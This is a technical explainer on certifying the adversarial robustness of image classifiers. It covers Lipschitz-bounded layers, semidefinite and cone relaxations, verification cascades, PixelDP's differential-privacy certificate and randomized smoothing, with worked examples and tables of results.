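Like the gradient SDP's bounds, LipSDP's constant applies to all images and does not depend on which units are stable near a particular image. In the *SDP-CROWN* comparison, LipSDP certified at most two percentage points more than the product of norms, probably because the retraining had already made that product a good estimate. Computing the constant took 62 seconds for the small fully connected network and about an hour for the two convolutional networks on which the undivided program finished. LipSDP has to split larger networks into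 pieces and multiply the pieces' constants, which brings back some of the looseness it was meant to remove.

It is also possible to design layers that satisfy a condition of this kind automatically. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use layers of the form

f(x) = x − 2W T⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

In the simplest version, T is a diagonal matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW. This makes T − WᵀW diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues.

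With Δp = WᵀΔx, the squared change in the layer's output is

‖Δx‖² − 4 Σ Δp_i Δz_i / T_i + 4‖W T⁻¹ Δz‖².

The slope condition makes the first sum at least Σ Δz_i²/T_i, and the choice of T makes ‖W T⁻¹ Δz‖² at most the same amount. The output therefore never changes by more than the input, for any weights W, and a stack of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The difference between two of its outputs changes by at most √2 times the length of the perturbation, so dividing the smallest margin by √2 gives a certified l2 radius without any solver. This design restricts the network, which may then fit the data less well, although designers have scaled networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds to ImageNet.

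### Networks without a small Lipschitz constant

SDP-CROWN is much weaker on networks not trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. Chiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, trace this partly to the shape of the sets that SDP-CROWN passes between layers. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid, usually a tilted one. SDP-CROWN encloses this in another ellipsoid whose axes line up with the units, which can be far too wide.

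For example, suppose two units compute p₁ = x₁ and p₂ = x₁ + 0.1x₂, with x in a ball. The two values are always nearly equal, so the set of possible pairs is a sliver along the diagonal. An ellipse with its axes along p₁ and p₂ has to be almost round to contain that sliver, which makes it about 20 times too wide across the diagonal. The relaxation then allows p₁ to be strongly positive while p₂ is strongly negative, which no input can cause. The same excess can recur at each later layer.

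The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the equation that connects a layer's inputs to the previous layer's outputs, so it still describes a thin set of possible inputs as thin. For an l2 attack, it describes the first layer's inputs exactly, and the only errors in its descriptions of later layers' inputs come from earlier layers. It also chooses its own slopes for its linear bounds. The original SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from α-CROWN, which chooses them for the larger box, and with those slopes the constant sometimes cannot be improved.

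Keeping the equation brings back a large semidefinite constraint. Chiu and colleagues replace it with scaled diagonal dominance, which requires the matrix to be diagonally dominant after its rows and columns are suitably rescaled. This condition is sufficient but not necessary to rule out negative eigenvalues, so the certificate remains valid but the bound is somewhat looser. A graphics processor can check the condition on convolutional layers without building the dense matrix.

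On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without Lipschitz regularisation, the method improved certified accuracy over the best earlier verifiers by 17% to 57.5%, and by 27% to 63.5% when combined with branch and bound. These gains suggest that much of the weakness of earlier l2 certificates on ordinary networks came from the verifiers rather than the networks. However, the tests covered only l2 attacks on small image datasets, and the gains may not carry over to the l-infinity setting, for which the activation SDP is best known.

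### Using the SDP only when cheaper tests fail

An image needs only one sound certificate, from any method. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) therefore run the LP on every image and the SDP only on those the LP fails to certify. The cascade still certifies every image that the SDP alone would. They tested it on two MNIST networks with 500 hidden units at l-infinity radius 0.1, one trained on the gradient SDP and the other on Wong and Kolter's LP bound.

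The SDP alone certified 88% of the images on both networks and took an average of 329 minutes per image, with up to nine programs of about 35 minutes each. The cascade certified the same 88%. It took 191 minutes on the SDP-trained network, where the LP certified 42% of the images, and 59 minutes on the LP-trained one, where the LP certified 82%. (One table gives the time per program in seconds where the text has minutes. If the seconds are right, every time is 60 times shorter but the relative savings are the same.)

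Those savings follow from the LP's success rate. Multiplying 329 minutes by 58% and by 18%, the shares that the LP failed to certify, gives 191 and 59 to the nearest minute. The cascade times therefore appear to have been calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that the SDP takes no longer on a difficult image than on an easy one.

Maleki and Adibi also solve the SDP in stages, starting with a few constraints and adding the rest only if the image remains uncertified. This reduced the SDP's running time on the SDP-trained network from 329 to 231 minutes. A simpler version they tested, which permanently leaves out two of the constraints, also certified 88% and took 152 minutes. On a sample image, its bounds differed from the full program's only in the fourth decimal place.

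### Keeping only a few products

An intermediate test that needs less computation makes a cascade more effective. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) starts from the triangle LP and adds a small number of the SDP's products. If a and b stand for the squares of two variables and c for the product of the variables, the 2 × 2 matrix with a and b on its diagonal and c elsewhere has no negative eigenvalues exactly when a and b are nonnegative and c² ≤ ab. These conditions form a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle with much less computation than a semidefinite constraint on a large matrix.

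The relaxation imposes the constraint on at most 32 pairs per hidden layer. It selects the pairs using a score that favours undecided units with wide intervals and a strong influence on the margin. It bounds the remaining products in the ReLU equation with simple intervals.

Checking pairs separately loses information even when every pair is included. In the vector picture, the pairwise condition keeps the cosine of each angle between −1 and 1 but does not require that a single set of vectors can form all the angles at once. For example, the pairwise conditions allow three vectors to each point opposite to the other two, which is impossible. The SDP's condition on the whole matrix rules this out.

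The loss is substantial on the SDP-trained MNIST network at radius 0.1:

| Method | Certified | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| LP | 12.3% | not reported |
| Second-order cones | 52.3% | 0.31 |
| SDP | 86.2% | 329 |
| Cascade by class | 86.2% | 70.6 |
| Cascade by class, SDP in stages | 86.2% | 45.1 |

The PGD attack failed on 90% of the images. The cone relaxation achieved just over half of the SDP's improvement over the LP and ran about 1,000 times faster than the SDP. For each rival class, the cascade by class tries the LP, the cone relaxation and the SDP in turn, stopping as soon as one rules the class out. Its running time of 70.6 minutes corresponds to solving about two SDPs per image instead of nine. Even the fastest version takes three quarters of an hour per handwritten digit.

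The savings from a cascade depend on the LP's share, which is 12% here, 42% in the earlier cascade paper and only 3% in the 2018 tests. The first two figures are for what both papers describe as the same kind of network, at the same radius and with the same average SDP time. Differences in the images, the weights or the limits on hidden units could each explain some of the variation, but readers can't assume that 42% is typical.

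Unlike the dense SDP, the cone relaxation also runs on convolutional networks. On one such network for CIFAR-10, with about a million parameters, it certified 41% of images compared with the LP's 2%, though at a radius of only 0.001. Maleki and colleagues also compared it with α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, on networks trained for certification. For a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers and a radius of 1/255, the cone relaxation certified 50% of 200 images and α,β-CROWN 49%, while PGD attacks showed that at most 51% could be certified. Across all the networks on which both methods finished, the cone relaxation certified between 0.3 percentage points fewer and 2.7 points more than α,β-CROWN, a difference of a handful of images at most. On CIFAR-10, it took about 305 seconds per image, compared with 120 for α,β-CROWN.

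The difference was larger when the researchers took two MNIST networks trained for radius 0.1 and tested them at 0.15. More units became undecided, and α,β-CROWN ran out of memory as the number of separate cases grew. The cone program, whose size is fixed, finished on all 300 images and certified 8% on one network and 7% on the other. PGD failed to break 32% and 34% respectively, so about a quarter of the images on each network were neither certified nor broken.

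## How does differential privacy certify a prediction?

In February 2018, a month after the gradient SDP appeared, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues at Columbia University published *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. The paper describes PixelDP, a defence that adds random noise near the start of a network and classifies by the average score over many draws of the noise. PixelDP's certificate doesn't require solving an optimisation program. The proof uses a theorem about privacy and doesn't depend on most of the network's internal structure.

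### A limit on what an output can reveal

Differential privacy was invented to protect people whose data is used in published statistics. Suppose a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients who have a certain disease, once before and once after a new patient arrives. Anyone who compares the two numbers can tell whether the new patient has it. If the hospital adds random noise to each number, the comparison reveals much less.

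The definition puts a limit on how much an output can reveal. Let F be a randomised computation, and let x and x′ be any two databases that differ in one row. F is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(F(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(F(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

From here on, δ is this privacy allowance, not the attacker's perturbation. The inequality must also hold with x and x′ swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an output that has a 10% chance with one database has at most an 11% chance with the other. If ε is 1, the limit is 27%. A nonzero δ adds a fixed amount to this limit, which matters most for outputs that are nearly impossible with one of the databases.

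An equivalent definition of differential privacy limits how well an observer who sees the output can guess which of two databases produced it. According to *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025), the rate of one kind of mistake plus e^ε times the rate of the other must be at least 1 − δ, and the same must hold with the two rates swapped. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, no observer can get both error rates below 25%, however much computing power they have.

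### The image as a database

PixelDP treats the image as the database, its pixels as the rows, and the network's list of class scores as the output. Two images count as neighbours if the distance between them, in a chosen norm, is at most the attack radius r.

Under differential privacy, the scores reveal almost nothing about which of two neighbouring images produced them, so an attacker who replaces one image with the other can't change the scores much. This robustness is a useful side effect of the definition. Nobody's privacy is at stake, because the image is not secret, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes this use of privacy as "conceptual rather than sociological".

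PixelDP differs from private training, which limits what a network's weights reveal about the people in its training data. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, stress that PixelDP does not protect the training data in this way, and they designed a system that aims to provide both this protection and certified robustness. Certified robustness can also be used to protect privacy. *Robust Privacy* (2026) starts from a certified prediction, which stays the same for all inputs within some radius, and uses that stability to protect the privacy of the input.

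### From private scores to a certificate

Suppose that every score lies between 0 and 1 and that the scores are (ε, δ)-private for all pairs of images within distance r. Let p_i(x) be the average score of class i over the noise. Lecuyer's team proved that for any image x′ within distance r of x,

p_i(x) ≤ e^ε · p_i(x′) + δ.

The proof rewrites the average of a random number between 0 and 1 as the integral of the probability that it exceeds t, for t from 0 to 1. (If the number is always 0.3, that probability is 1 up to t = 0.3 and 0 afterwards, so the integral is 0.3.) For each t, "the score exceeds t" is one of the sets S in the definition of privacy. Writing F_i for the score of class i,

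p_i(x) = ∫₀¹ P(F_i(x) > t) dt ≤ ∫₀¹ [e^ε · P(F_i(x′) > t) + δ] dt = e^ε · p_i(x′) + δ.

This argument depends on the limits on the scores. If scores could go up to b, the last term would be bδ. An early version of the paper stated the result incorrectly for outputs that can be negative. Lecuyer and his co-authors later corrected the mistake, which did not affect classification because scores there are never negative.

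Now let y be the class with the highest average score on x, and let j be a rival. Applying the bound to y limits how far the top score can fall:

p_y(x′) ≥ (p_y(x) − δ) / e^ε.

Applying it to j, with the two images swapped, limits how far the rival's score can rise:

p_j(x′) ≤ e^ε · p_j(x) + δ.

The prediction can't change if the first limit is above the second. Multiplying both by e^ε and rearranging gives the PixelDP certificate. The prediction is robust at radius r if, for every rival j,

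p_y(x) > e^(2ε) · p_j(x) + (1 + e^ε)δ.

The factor e^(2ε) combines one factor of e^ε for the fall of the top score with another for the rise of the rival's.

### Why δ is not a failure probability

In privacy work, people often read δ as the probability that the guarantee fails. PixelDP uses δ = 0.05, so under that reading its certificate would fail 5% of the time, too often for it to count as a proof.

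The certificate concerns average scores, and an average over all possible noise is a fixed number. Suppose the noise fails to hide the attacker's change on 5% of draws, and the top class's score drops from 1 to 0 each time. The average then falls by 0.05. This is the largest drop these draws can cause, because no score can move by more than 1, and the term (1 + e^ε)δ accounts for it. If the averages are exact, the certificate holds with certainty for any δ, though a larger δ makes the condition harder to meet.

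### How much noise privacy requires

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, Δ, of whatever the network computes before adding the noise. Δ is the largest change in that computation's output per unit change in the image. If the network adds noise directly to the pixels, no computation comes before the noise, so Δ is 1.

PixelDP can use two kinds of noise. A Laplace distribution has a density proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b sets its width. An attack of size r moves the centre of the noise by at most Δr, measured in the l1 norm. That multiplies or divides the density at any point by at most e^(Δr/b). Choosing b = Δr/ε makes this factor e^ε, so Laplace noise gives δ = 0. Its standard deviation is √2·b, or

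σ = √2 · Δr / ε.

Gaussian noise has lighter tails, and its sensitivity uses the l2 norm on the output side. Here the ratio of the two densities has no upper limit, because it keeps growing further out in the tail. A value of δ above zero covers the rare draws on which the ratio exceeds e^ε. The standard formula is

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δr / ε, for ε up to 1.

*Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) lists many papers that overlooked the limit on ε and used the formula at values where it does not provide the promised privacy. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) proves that for large ε the noise must be at least Δr/√(2ε), which shrinks more slowly than the formula's noise as ε grows. With δ = 0.05, the formula certainly gives too little noise once ε passes about 13, and a robustness certificate based on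 it would then be invalid.

### A worked example

Take ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and an l2 attack radius of 0.1, with Gaussian noise added to the pixels. The noise level is

σ = √(2 ln 25) × 0.1 = 2.537 × 0.1 = 0.254.

Suppose the average scores are 0.90 for the top class and 0.09 for the runner-up. The top score must exceed

e² × 0.09 + (1 + e) × 0.05 = 0.665 + 0.186 = 0.851.

Since 0.90 is above 0.851, no l2 perturbation of length up to 0.1 can change the prediction. The margin is narrow. In the worst case the proof allows, the top score falls to 0.85/e = 0.313 and the runner-up rises to 0.09e + 0.05 = 0.295.

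Much of this apparent danger comes from a loose bound in the proof. The bound on average scores also applies to the sum of the other classes' scores, which is 0.10. That sum can rise to at most 0.10e + 0.05 = 0.32, so the top score can't fall below 0.68. PixelDP's condition gives a weaker bound because it limits the top score's fall by a ratio and doesn't use the fact that the scores add up to 1.

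The noise formula also prescribes more noise than necessary. Balle and Wang derived the exact relation between σ, ε and δ for Gaussian noise, under which ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 require a noise level of only 0.133, about half of the 0.254 that the formula prescribes. Keeping the noise at 0.254 instead reduces δ to about 0.001, which lowers the threshold in the example from 0.851 to 0.669.

### Placing the noise inside the network

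Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, meaning that any computation that uses only a private output is itself private, with the same ε and δ. The guarantee at the noise layer therefore extends to the final scores. This is true whatever the later layers compute, because each set of final scores corresponds to some set of values at the noise layer, and the privacy inequality holds for every set there.

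The later layers can therefore be of any type and number, as long as they receive no information about the image that bypasses the noise. A skip connection, which passes a layer's output directly to a much later layer, would invalidate the proof if it ran from before the noise to after it.

Lecuyer's team considered four places for the noise.

**In the image.** The sensitivity is 1 for both l1 and l2 attacks, so no analysis is necessary.

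When noise is added after the first layer, which is usually linear, the sensitivity depends on that layer's weight matrix W. Against l2 attacks, the sensitivity for Gaussian noise is the largest singular value of W. Against l1 attacks, it is the largest Euclidean norm among W's columns for Gaussian noise and the largest l1 norm among them for Laplace noise. The same rules apply to a convolution once it is unrolled into a matrix. Against l-infinity attacks, the exact sensitivity is hard to compute, and the team's substitute bounds led to weak certificates.

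If the noise is added deeper in the network, the combined sensitivity of the layers before it is at most the product of their individual sensitivities. This bound gets looser with every layer, for the same reason that multiplying spectral norms overestimates a network's Lipschitz constant. Lecuyer and colleagues also saw no workable sensitivity bound for batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales its inputs. They recommend placing the noise early.

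The noise layer can go in a small, separate auto-encoder placed in front of an existing classifier. An auto-encoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, often to remove noise from it. The combination is private because post-processing preserves differential privacy, and the classifier's structure stays unchanged. This made the method feasible on ImageNet, because the team could use a classifier that Google had already trained.

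### Holding the sensitivity fixed during training

The proof requires noise only at prediction time. However, a network trained without noise performs poorly when noise is added, and Lecuyer's team found that its certified accuracy was close to zero. They therefore trained with noise as well, using one random draw per training image and the ordinary classification loss.

If the noise comes after the first layer, training can shrink the certified radius. Suppose gradient descent makes the first layer's weights ten times larger and the next layer's ten times smaller. The network computes the same function as before, except that the noise is ten times weaker relative to the signal. This improves accuracy, so training tends to push the weights in this direction. But the sensitivity also grows tenfold, so the same noise certifies a radius only a tenth as large.

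PixelDP keeps the sensitivity of the layers before the noise at or below 1. For l1 attacks, the training procedure rescales the columns of the weight matrix. For l2 attacks, a projection after each gradient step brings the singular values back to 1. The layers after the noise can change freely.

Lecuyer and colleagues note that attackers broke some earlier randomised defences that did not scale their noise to the sensitivity of the layers before it. Another design added noise in every layer, but one properly scaled noise layer is enough because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing.

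### Estimating the averages

PixelDP uses the Monte Carlo method to estimate a deep network's average score under random noise, because nobody can compute the exact average. It runs the network n times on the same image with fresh noise each time, averages the scores for each class, and places a confidence interval around each average. The certificate uses the lower end of the top class's interval and the upper end of each rival's.

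One way to set the width is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any random number between 0 and 1. With k classes, all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least η if each extends on either side of its average by

√(ln(2k/(1 − η)) / (2n)).

For ten classes, 95% confidence and 300 draws, the Hoeffding interval extends 0.10 either side of each estimated score. The worked example would then fail certification, because the top score might be as low as 0.80 and the runner-up's as high as 0.19, which raises the threshold above 1. Certifying it with Hoeffding intervals would take about 88,000 draws, because its exact top score exceeds the threshold by only 0.05 and the condition multiplies any error in the runner-up's score by e², or about 7.4.

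Hoeffding's inequality gives unnecessarily wide intervals for scores near 0 or 1, which vary little from draw to draw. Lecuyer's team also used bounds that account for the observed variance. In an appendix, they tried replacing each draw's scores with a vote, 1 for the winning class and 0 for the rest. Votes can be counted, which allows the use of the exact Clopper–Pearson interval. If all 300 draws vote for the same class, the intervals put that class's average at 0.98 or more and every other class's at 0.02 or less, which easily passes the test at ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. With Hoeffding intervals, even this unanimous vote would fail. In their tests, voting raised the certified accuracy but slightly lowered the accuracy under actual attacks.

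The method's only real chance of failure comes from the confidence level. With 95% confidence, up to 5% of the certificates could be based on a bad estimate. More draws can make this chance as small as desired. An attacker can raise it only by submitting the same picture many times or by controlling the source of randomness.

The certificate only requires each draw to be private, because its bound applies to the exact average, which the 300 draws estimate. Averaging 300 noisy versions of a secret record would reveal much of it, but that doesn't matter here because the image isn't secret.

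### The cost in accuracy

Lecuyer's team tested PixelDP on five image datasets, setting the noise for ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. They trained networks on each dataset for several design radii, the l2 attack radii that determine the noise level. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they placed an auto-encoder in front of Google's Inception-v3. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Design radius | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) | MNIST |
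|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77.5% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| 0.03 | not tested | 93.3% | 73.4% | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.1 | 68.3% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.3 | 57.7% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 79.6% | 98.2% |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 28.2% | 11% |

At a design radius of 0.1, the noise lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points on ImageNet and by almost nothing on MNIST. At 1.0, every network loses at least half of its accuracy, and the MNIST network does about as well as guessing. (The paper's text gives 37.7% as the CIFAR-10 accuracy at radius 1.0, but that is the ImageNet figure.)

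### Certified accuracy

The design radius sets the noise level, but each image gets its own certified radius. The software searches for the largest radius at which the condition still holds at that noise level. For a given δ, doubling the radius doubles ε, which makes the condition harder to meet, so a confident prediction can be certified at a larger radius than a less confident one.

On ImageNet, the network with a design radius of 0.1 reached a certified accuracy of 59% at radius 0.09. It classified 68.3% of unaltered images correctly, so about six in seven of its correct predictions were certified at that radius. The network with a design radius of 0.3 reached a certified accuracy of 40% at radius 0.2. No earlier defence had certified predictions on a dataset of this size.

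More noise lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. On CIFAR-10, the network designed for a radius of 0.03 had the highest certified accuracy up to that radius. The network designed for 0.1 was best from there to 0.14, and the one designed for 0.3 was best beyond that.

The second of these crossover points probably reflects a ceiling in the method. Even if the top class scores 1 and every rival scores 0, the condition requires (1 + e^ε)δ to be less than 1. With ε capped at 1, δ must then be below 0.269. For the noise level of 0.254, the Gaussian formula gives a radius of at most 0.145, however confident the network is. (The appendix reports a certified l1 radius of 0.19 for a Gaussian network with a design radius of 0.1. That exceeds the ceiling, so either the layer's true sensitivity was below 1 or ε went above its limit.)

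### Accuracy under attack

The networks withstood attacks much larger than their certificates covered. Lecuyer and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 images, averaging the gradient over 20 noise draws at each step so that randomness alone would not defeat the attack. At an l2 radius of 0.5, the accuracy of undefended Inception fell to 11%, while the version with a design radius of 0.1 stayed above 60%. At a radius of 1.5, accuracy was 0% without the defence and 30% with it.

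A proof that stops below 0.145 doesn't show whether this robustness is real or the attack was too weak. The proof certainly accounts for part of the gap, because later researchers proved larger radii for the same Gaussian noise. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes the radii obtained from privacy as sound but slack. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) showed that a more detailed form of differential privacy also gives the larger radii, so the slack comes from the (ε, δ) summary and not from the link to privacy.

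On CIFAR-10, PixelDP matched the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD, both in ordinary accuracy (87.0% versus 87.3%) and under l2 attacks up to a radius of about 1.2. The l2 comparison favoured PixelDP, because Mądry's training had targeted l-infinity attacks. Mądry's network was clearly better under those attacks.

An application may also be able to act only on certified predictions and send the rest to a person. More than 60% of the CIFAR-10 predictions had a certified radius of at least 0.05, and 93.9% of these were correct. Under attack, these predictions were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than those of Mądry's network. However, the comparison includes only PixelDP's most confident predictions but all predictions from Mądry's network, including those on difficult images.

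### Running time

Training with PixelDP takes hardly any longer than ordinary training. One step on the CIFAR-10 network took 0.66 seconds instead of 0.65. Training against PGD or on a convex bound adds much more computation to every step.

Most of the extra computation happens at prediction time. Lecuyer's team found that a certificate typically required 300 draws, which took 0.42 seconds per image, 42 times as long as the 0.01 seconds for a single run. If the application only needs the label, 25 draws are enough and the slowdown is threefold. With 300 draws per image, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 70 minutes on one graphics processor, whereas the activation SDP needed 25 minutes for one MNIST image.

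### Why this reached ImageNet

A convex relaxation has to track the attacker's perturbation through every layer. For an ImageNet picture, the SDP matrix would take up 575 gigabytes for the pixels alone. Lecuyer's team noted that Wong and Kolter had called parts of their own method "completely infeasible" on ImageNet.

PixelDP tracks the perturbation only up to the point where noise is added. In the ImageNet system, that covers one convolution at the start of the auto-encoder. Everything after that, including all of Inception, affects the proof only through its average scores. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) makes the same point about the later Gaussian certificate, which depends on the score, the noise level and the radius but not on the network's architecture. A larger network makes each draw slower without making the proof longer.

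The number of classes also has little effect on PixelDP. It estimates every class's score from the same noise draws, whereas the activation SDP would require solving 999 programs for each ImageNet image. Going from ten classes to 1,000 widens PixelDP's Hoeffding intervals by a third.

PixelDP certifies a different classifier from the one its user started with. Convex methods can certify an existing network, but PixelDP's guarantee applies to the average output of a noisy network. The noise makes the proof possible but also removes information from the image, so PixelDP loses accuracy in exchange for avoiding the heavy computation that convex methods require.

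### The size of the certified radius

An l2 radius of 0.1 is very small for a large picture. It would let an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by about 25 steps on the 255-step scale. If the attacker instead spread the change evenly over the 268,203 colour values of an ImageNet picture, each would change by a twentieth of a step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record.

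The noise is much larger than the changes it guards against. If the system added it directly to the pixels, noise at a level of 0.254 would typically shift each colour value by about 65 steps. Even at a design radius of 1.0, a change spread evenly across the picture would shift each colour value by only half a step. With the noise set for that radius, the ImageNet network classified only 37.7% of unaltered pictures correctly.

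## How did the privacy bound become randomized smoothing?

By February 2019, a year after PixelDP, two papers had proved larger certified radii for the same Gaussian noise. The later one, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), gave the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can support. Its proof did not use differential privacy, so the paper called the method randomized smoothing instead of PixelDP. In this method, a base classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label.

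PixelDP averages scores instead of counting votes, but the later bounds cover both methods. They still hold when the base classifier chooses its label at random. If it chooses each label with probability equal to that label's score, the vote shares equal the average scores.

### Where the privacy bound loses

In the earlier example, the noise level σ is 0.254 and the average scores are 0.90 for the top class and 0.09 for the runner-up. With the best choice of ε, PixelDP's condition certifies an l2 radius of 0.104.

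Most of the loss comes from the standard formula that links the noise to ε and δ. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. At ε = 0, differential privacy means that no event's probability changes by more than δ. For Gaussian noise and an attack of length r, the exact value is

δ = 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1.

At ε = 0, the top score can fall by at most δ and the runner-up's can rise by at most δ, so the prediction is safe as long as 2δ is below the gap of 0.81, which holds up to a radius of 0.270. The standard formula doesn't cover this case because the noise it requires becomes infinite at ε = 0.

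The remaining loss comes from using one value of δ for every class. At radius 0.270, δ is about 0.405, and only a probability that starts at about 0.70 can fall by that much. A class probability that starts at 0.90 can fall by at most 0.31. A tighter bound therefore has to use each class's probability.

### The Rényi bound

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced ε and δ with the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are. For an order α above 1, it is

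D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where E_Q is the average over draws from Q. The proof compares the noisy copies of the original image with the noisy copies of the attacked one. These form two Gaussian distributions whose centres are r apart, and their divergence is αr²/(2σ²). Running a classifier on the copies can't increase the divergence, so the two distributions of predicted labels differ by at most this amount.

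Li's team then worked out how much divergence it takes to change the winner. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up on the original image. The cheapest change makes the two classes equally likely, and it requires a divergence of at least

−log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = (½(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)).

M is a kind of average of p_A and p_B. If αr²/(2σ²) is below this threshold for at least one order α, the prediction can't change, so the software can choose the best α for each image. In the example, an α of about 1.45 gives a radius of 0.271.

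The same argument improves PixelDP's bound for l1 attacks, which uses Laplace noise. With noise of width b, PixelDP certifies a radius of (b/2) · ln(p_A/p_B), or 1.15b in the example. Li and colleagues obtained −b · ln(1 − p_A + p_B), or 1.66b, and cite a proof that no better bound exists when there are only two classes.

### The exact Gaussian bound

Suppose we know only that the base classifier assigns the top class, A, to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. Cohen's team asked directly for the worst case, which is how small that share could be for an attacked image at distance r from x.

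The set of inputs on which the classifier answers A could have any shape. Its probability under the Gaussian centred at x must be at least p_A, and the worst case is the set with the lowest probability under the Gaussian centred at the attacked image. Let t be the position of a point along the direction of the attack, measured from x. At that point, the density of the second Gaussian divided by the density of the first is

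exp((2rt − r²)/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on t and rises with it. The worst set therefore consists of all the points below some threshold on t. Replacing some of them with points beyond the threshold, while keeping the set's probability around x the same, could only increase its probability around the attacked image, because the ratio is higher there. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart, uses the same argument.

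The problem now has only one dimension. For the set to have probability p_A under the first Gaussian, the threshold must be at t = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The second Gaussian is centred at t = r, so it gives the set a probability of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

The top class can't fall below this value. By the same reasoning, the runner-up can't rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The prediction is safe while the first number exceeds the second. Since Φ always increases, we can compare what is inside the brackets, which gives the certified radius

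R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.282 and Φ⁻¹(0.09) is −1.341, so R is 0.127 × 2.622 = 0.333.

| Bound | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|
| PixelDP | 0.104 |
| ε = 0 with the exact δ | 0.270 |
| Rényi divergence | 0.271 |
| Neyman–Pearson | 0.333 |

The difference is clearest at radius 0.1. With ε = 1, PixelDP's proof guarantees only that the top score stays at or above 0.313 and the runner-up's score stays at or below 0.295. In fact, no attack of that length can push the top score below 0.813 or the runner-up's above 0.172.

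### In what sense the bound is tight

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula can't be improved without more information. For every attack longer than R, there is a base classifier that has the given probabilities at x but whose smoothed prediction changes under that attack. This classifier outputs A on one side of a flat boundary and the rival class beyond a second one, both perpendicular to the attack.

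A smoothed network's prediction can stay the same well beyond R. For a linear classifier with two classes, R equals the distance to the decision boundary, so the prediction can change just beyond it. But when the boundary is curved, R can be much smaller than the true robust radius. Suppose that the input is a single number, σ is 1, and the base classifier outputs "no" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "yes" everywhere else. At 0, it outputs "yes" for 54% of noisy copies, so the formula certifies a radius of 0.1. But the share of "no" outputs never exceeds 46% at any input, so the smoothed prediction is always "yes" and the true radius is infinite.

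Proving a larger radius for a particular network would require information about how its answers vary from input to input. For a large network, getting this information requires the computation that smoothing was designed to avoid.

### Certification in practice

Like PixelDP, randomized smoothing has to estimate its probabilities from samples. The procedure that Cohen's team used has four steps:

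1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower limit on p_A that is correct with 99.9% confidence, using the Clopper–Pearson interval.
4. If this limit is above ½, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new draws because the class that won the first count may have won partly by luck, so reusing those votes would overstate its probability. The last step counts all votes for other classes as votes for one rival class, so p_B equals 1 − p_A. This changes the radius little, because Cohen and colleagues found that the remaining votes usually go mostly to one runner-up. In the example, it lowers the radius from 0.333 to 0.326. Sampling error lowers it again, to 0.321 if 90,000 of the 100,000 votes go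 to the top class.

Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. With ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the base classifier, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on one graphics processor.

Predicting a label takes far fewer draws than certifying it. With 100 draws, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures. Raising the number to 10,000 cut abstentions to 1%. An attacker can still make abstentions more common without exceeding the certified radius. The certificate guarantees that the top class keeps its lead, but close to the radius that lead may be too small for a limited number of draws to confirm.

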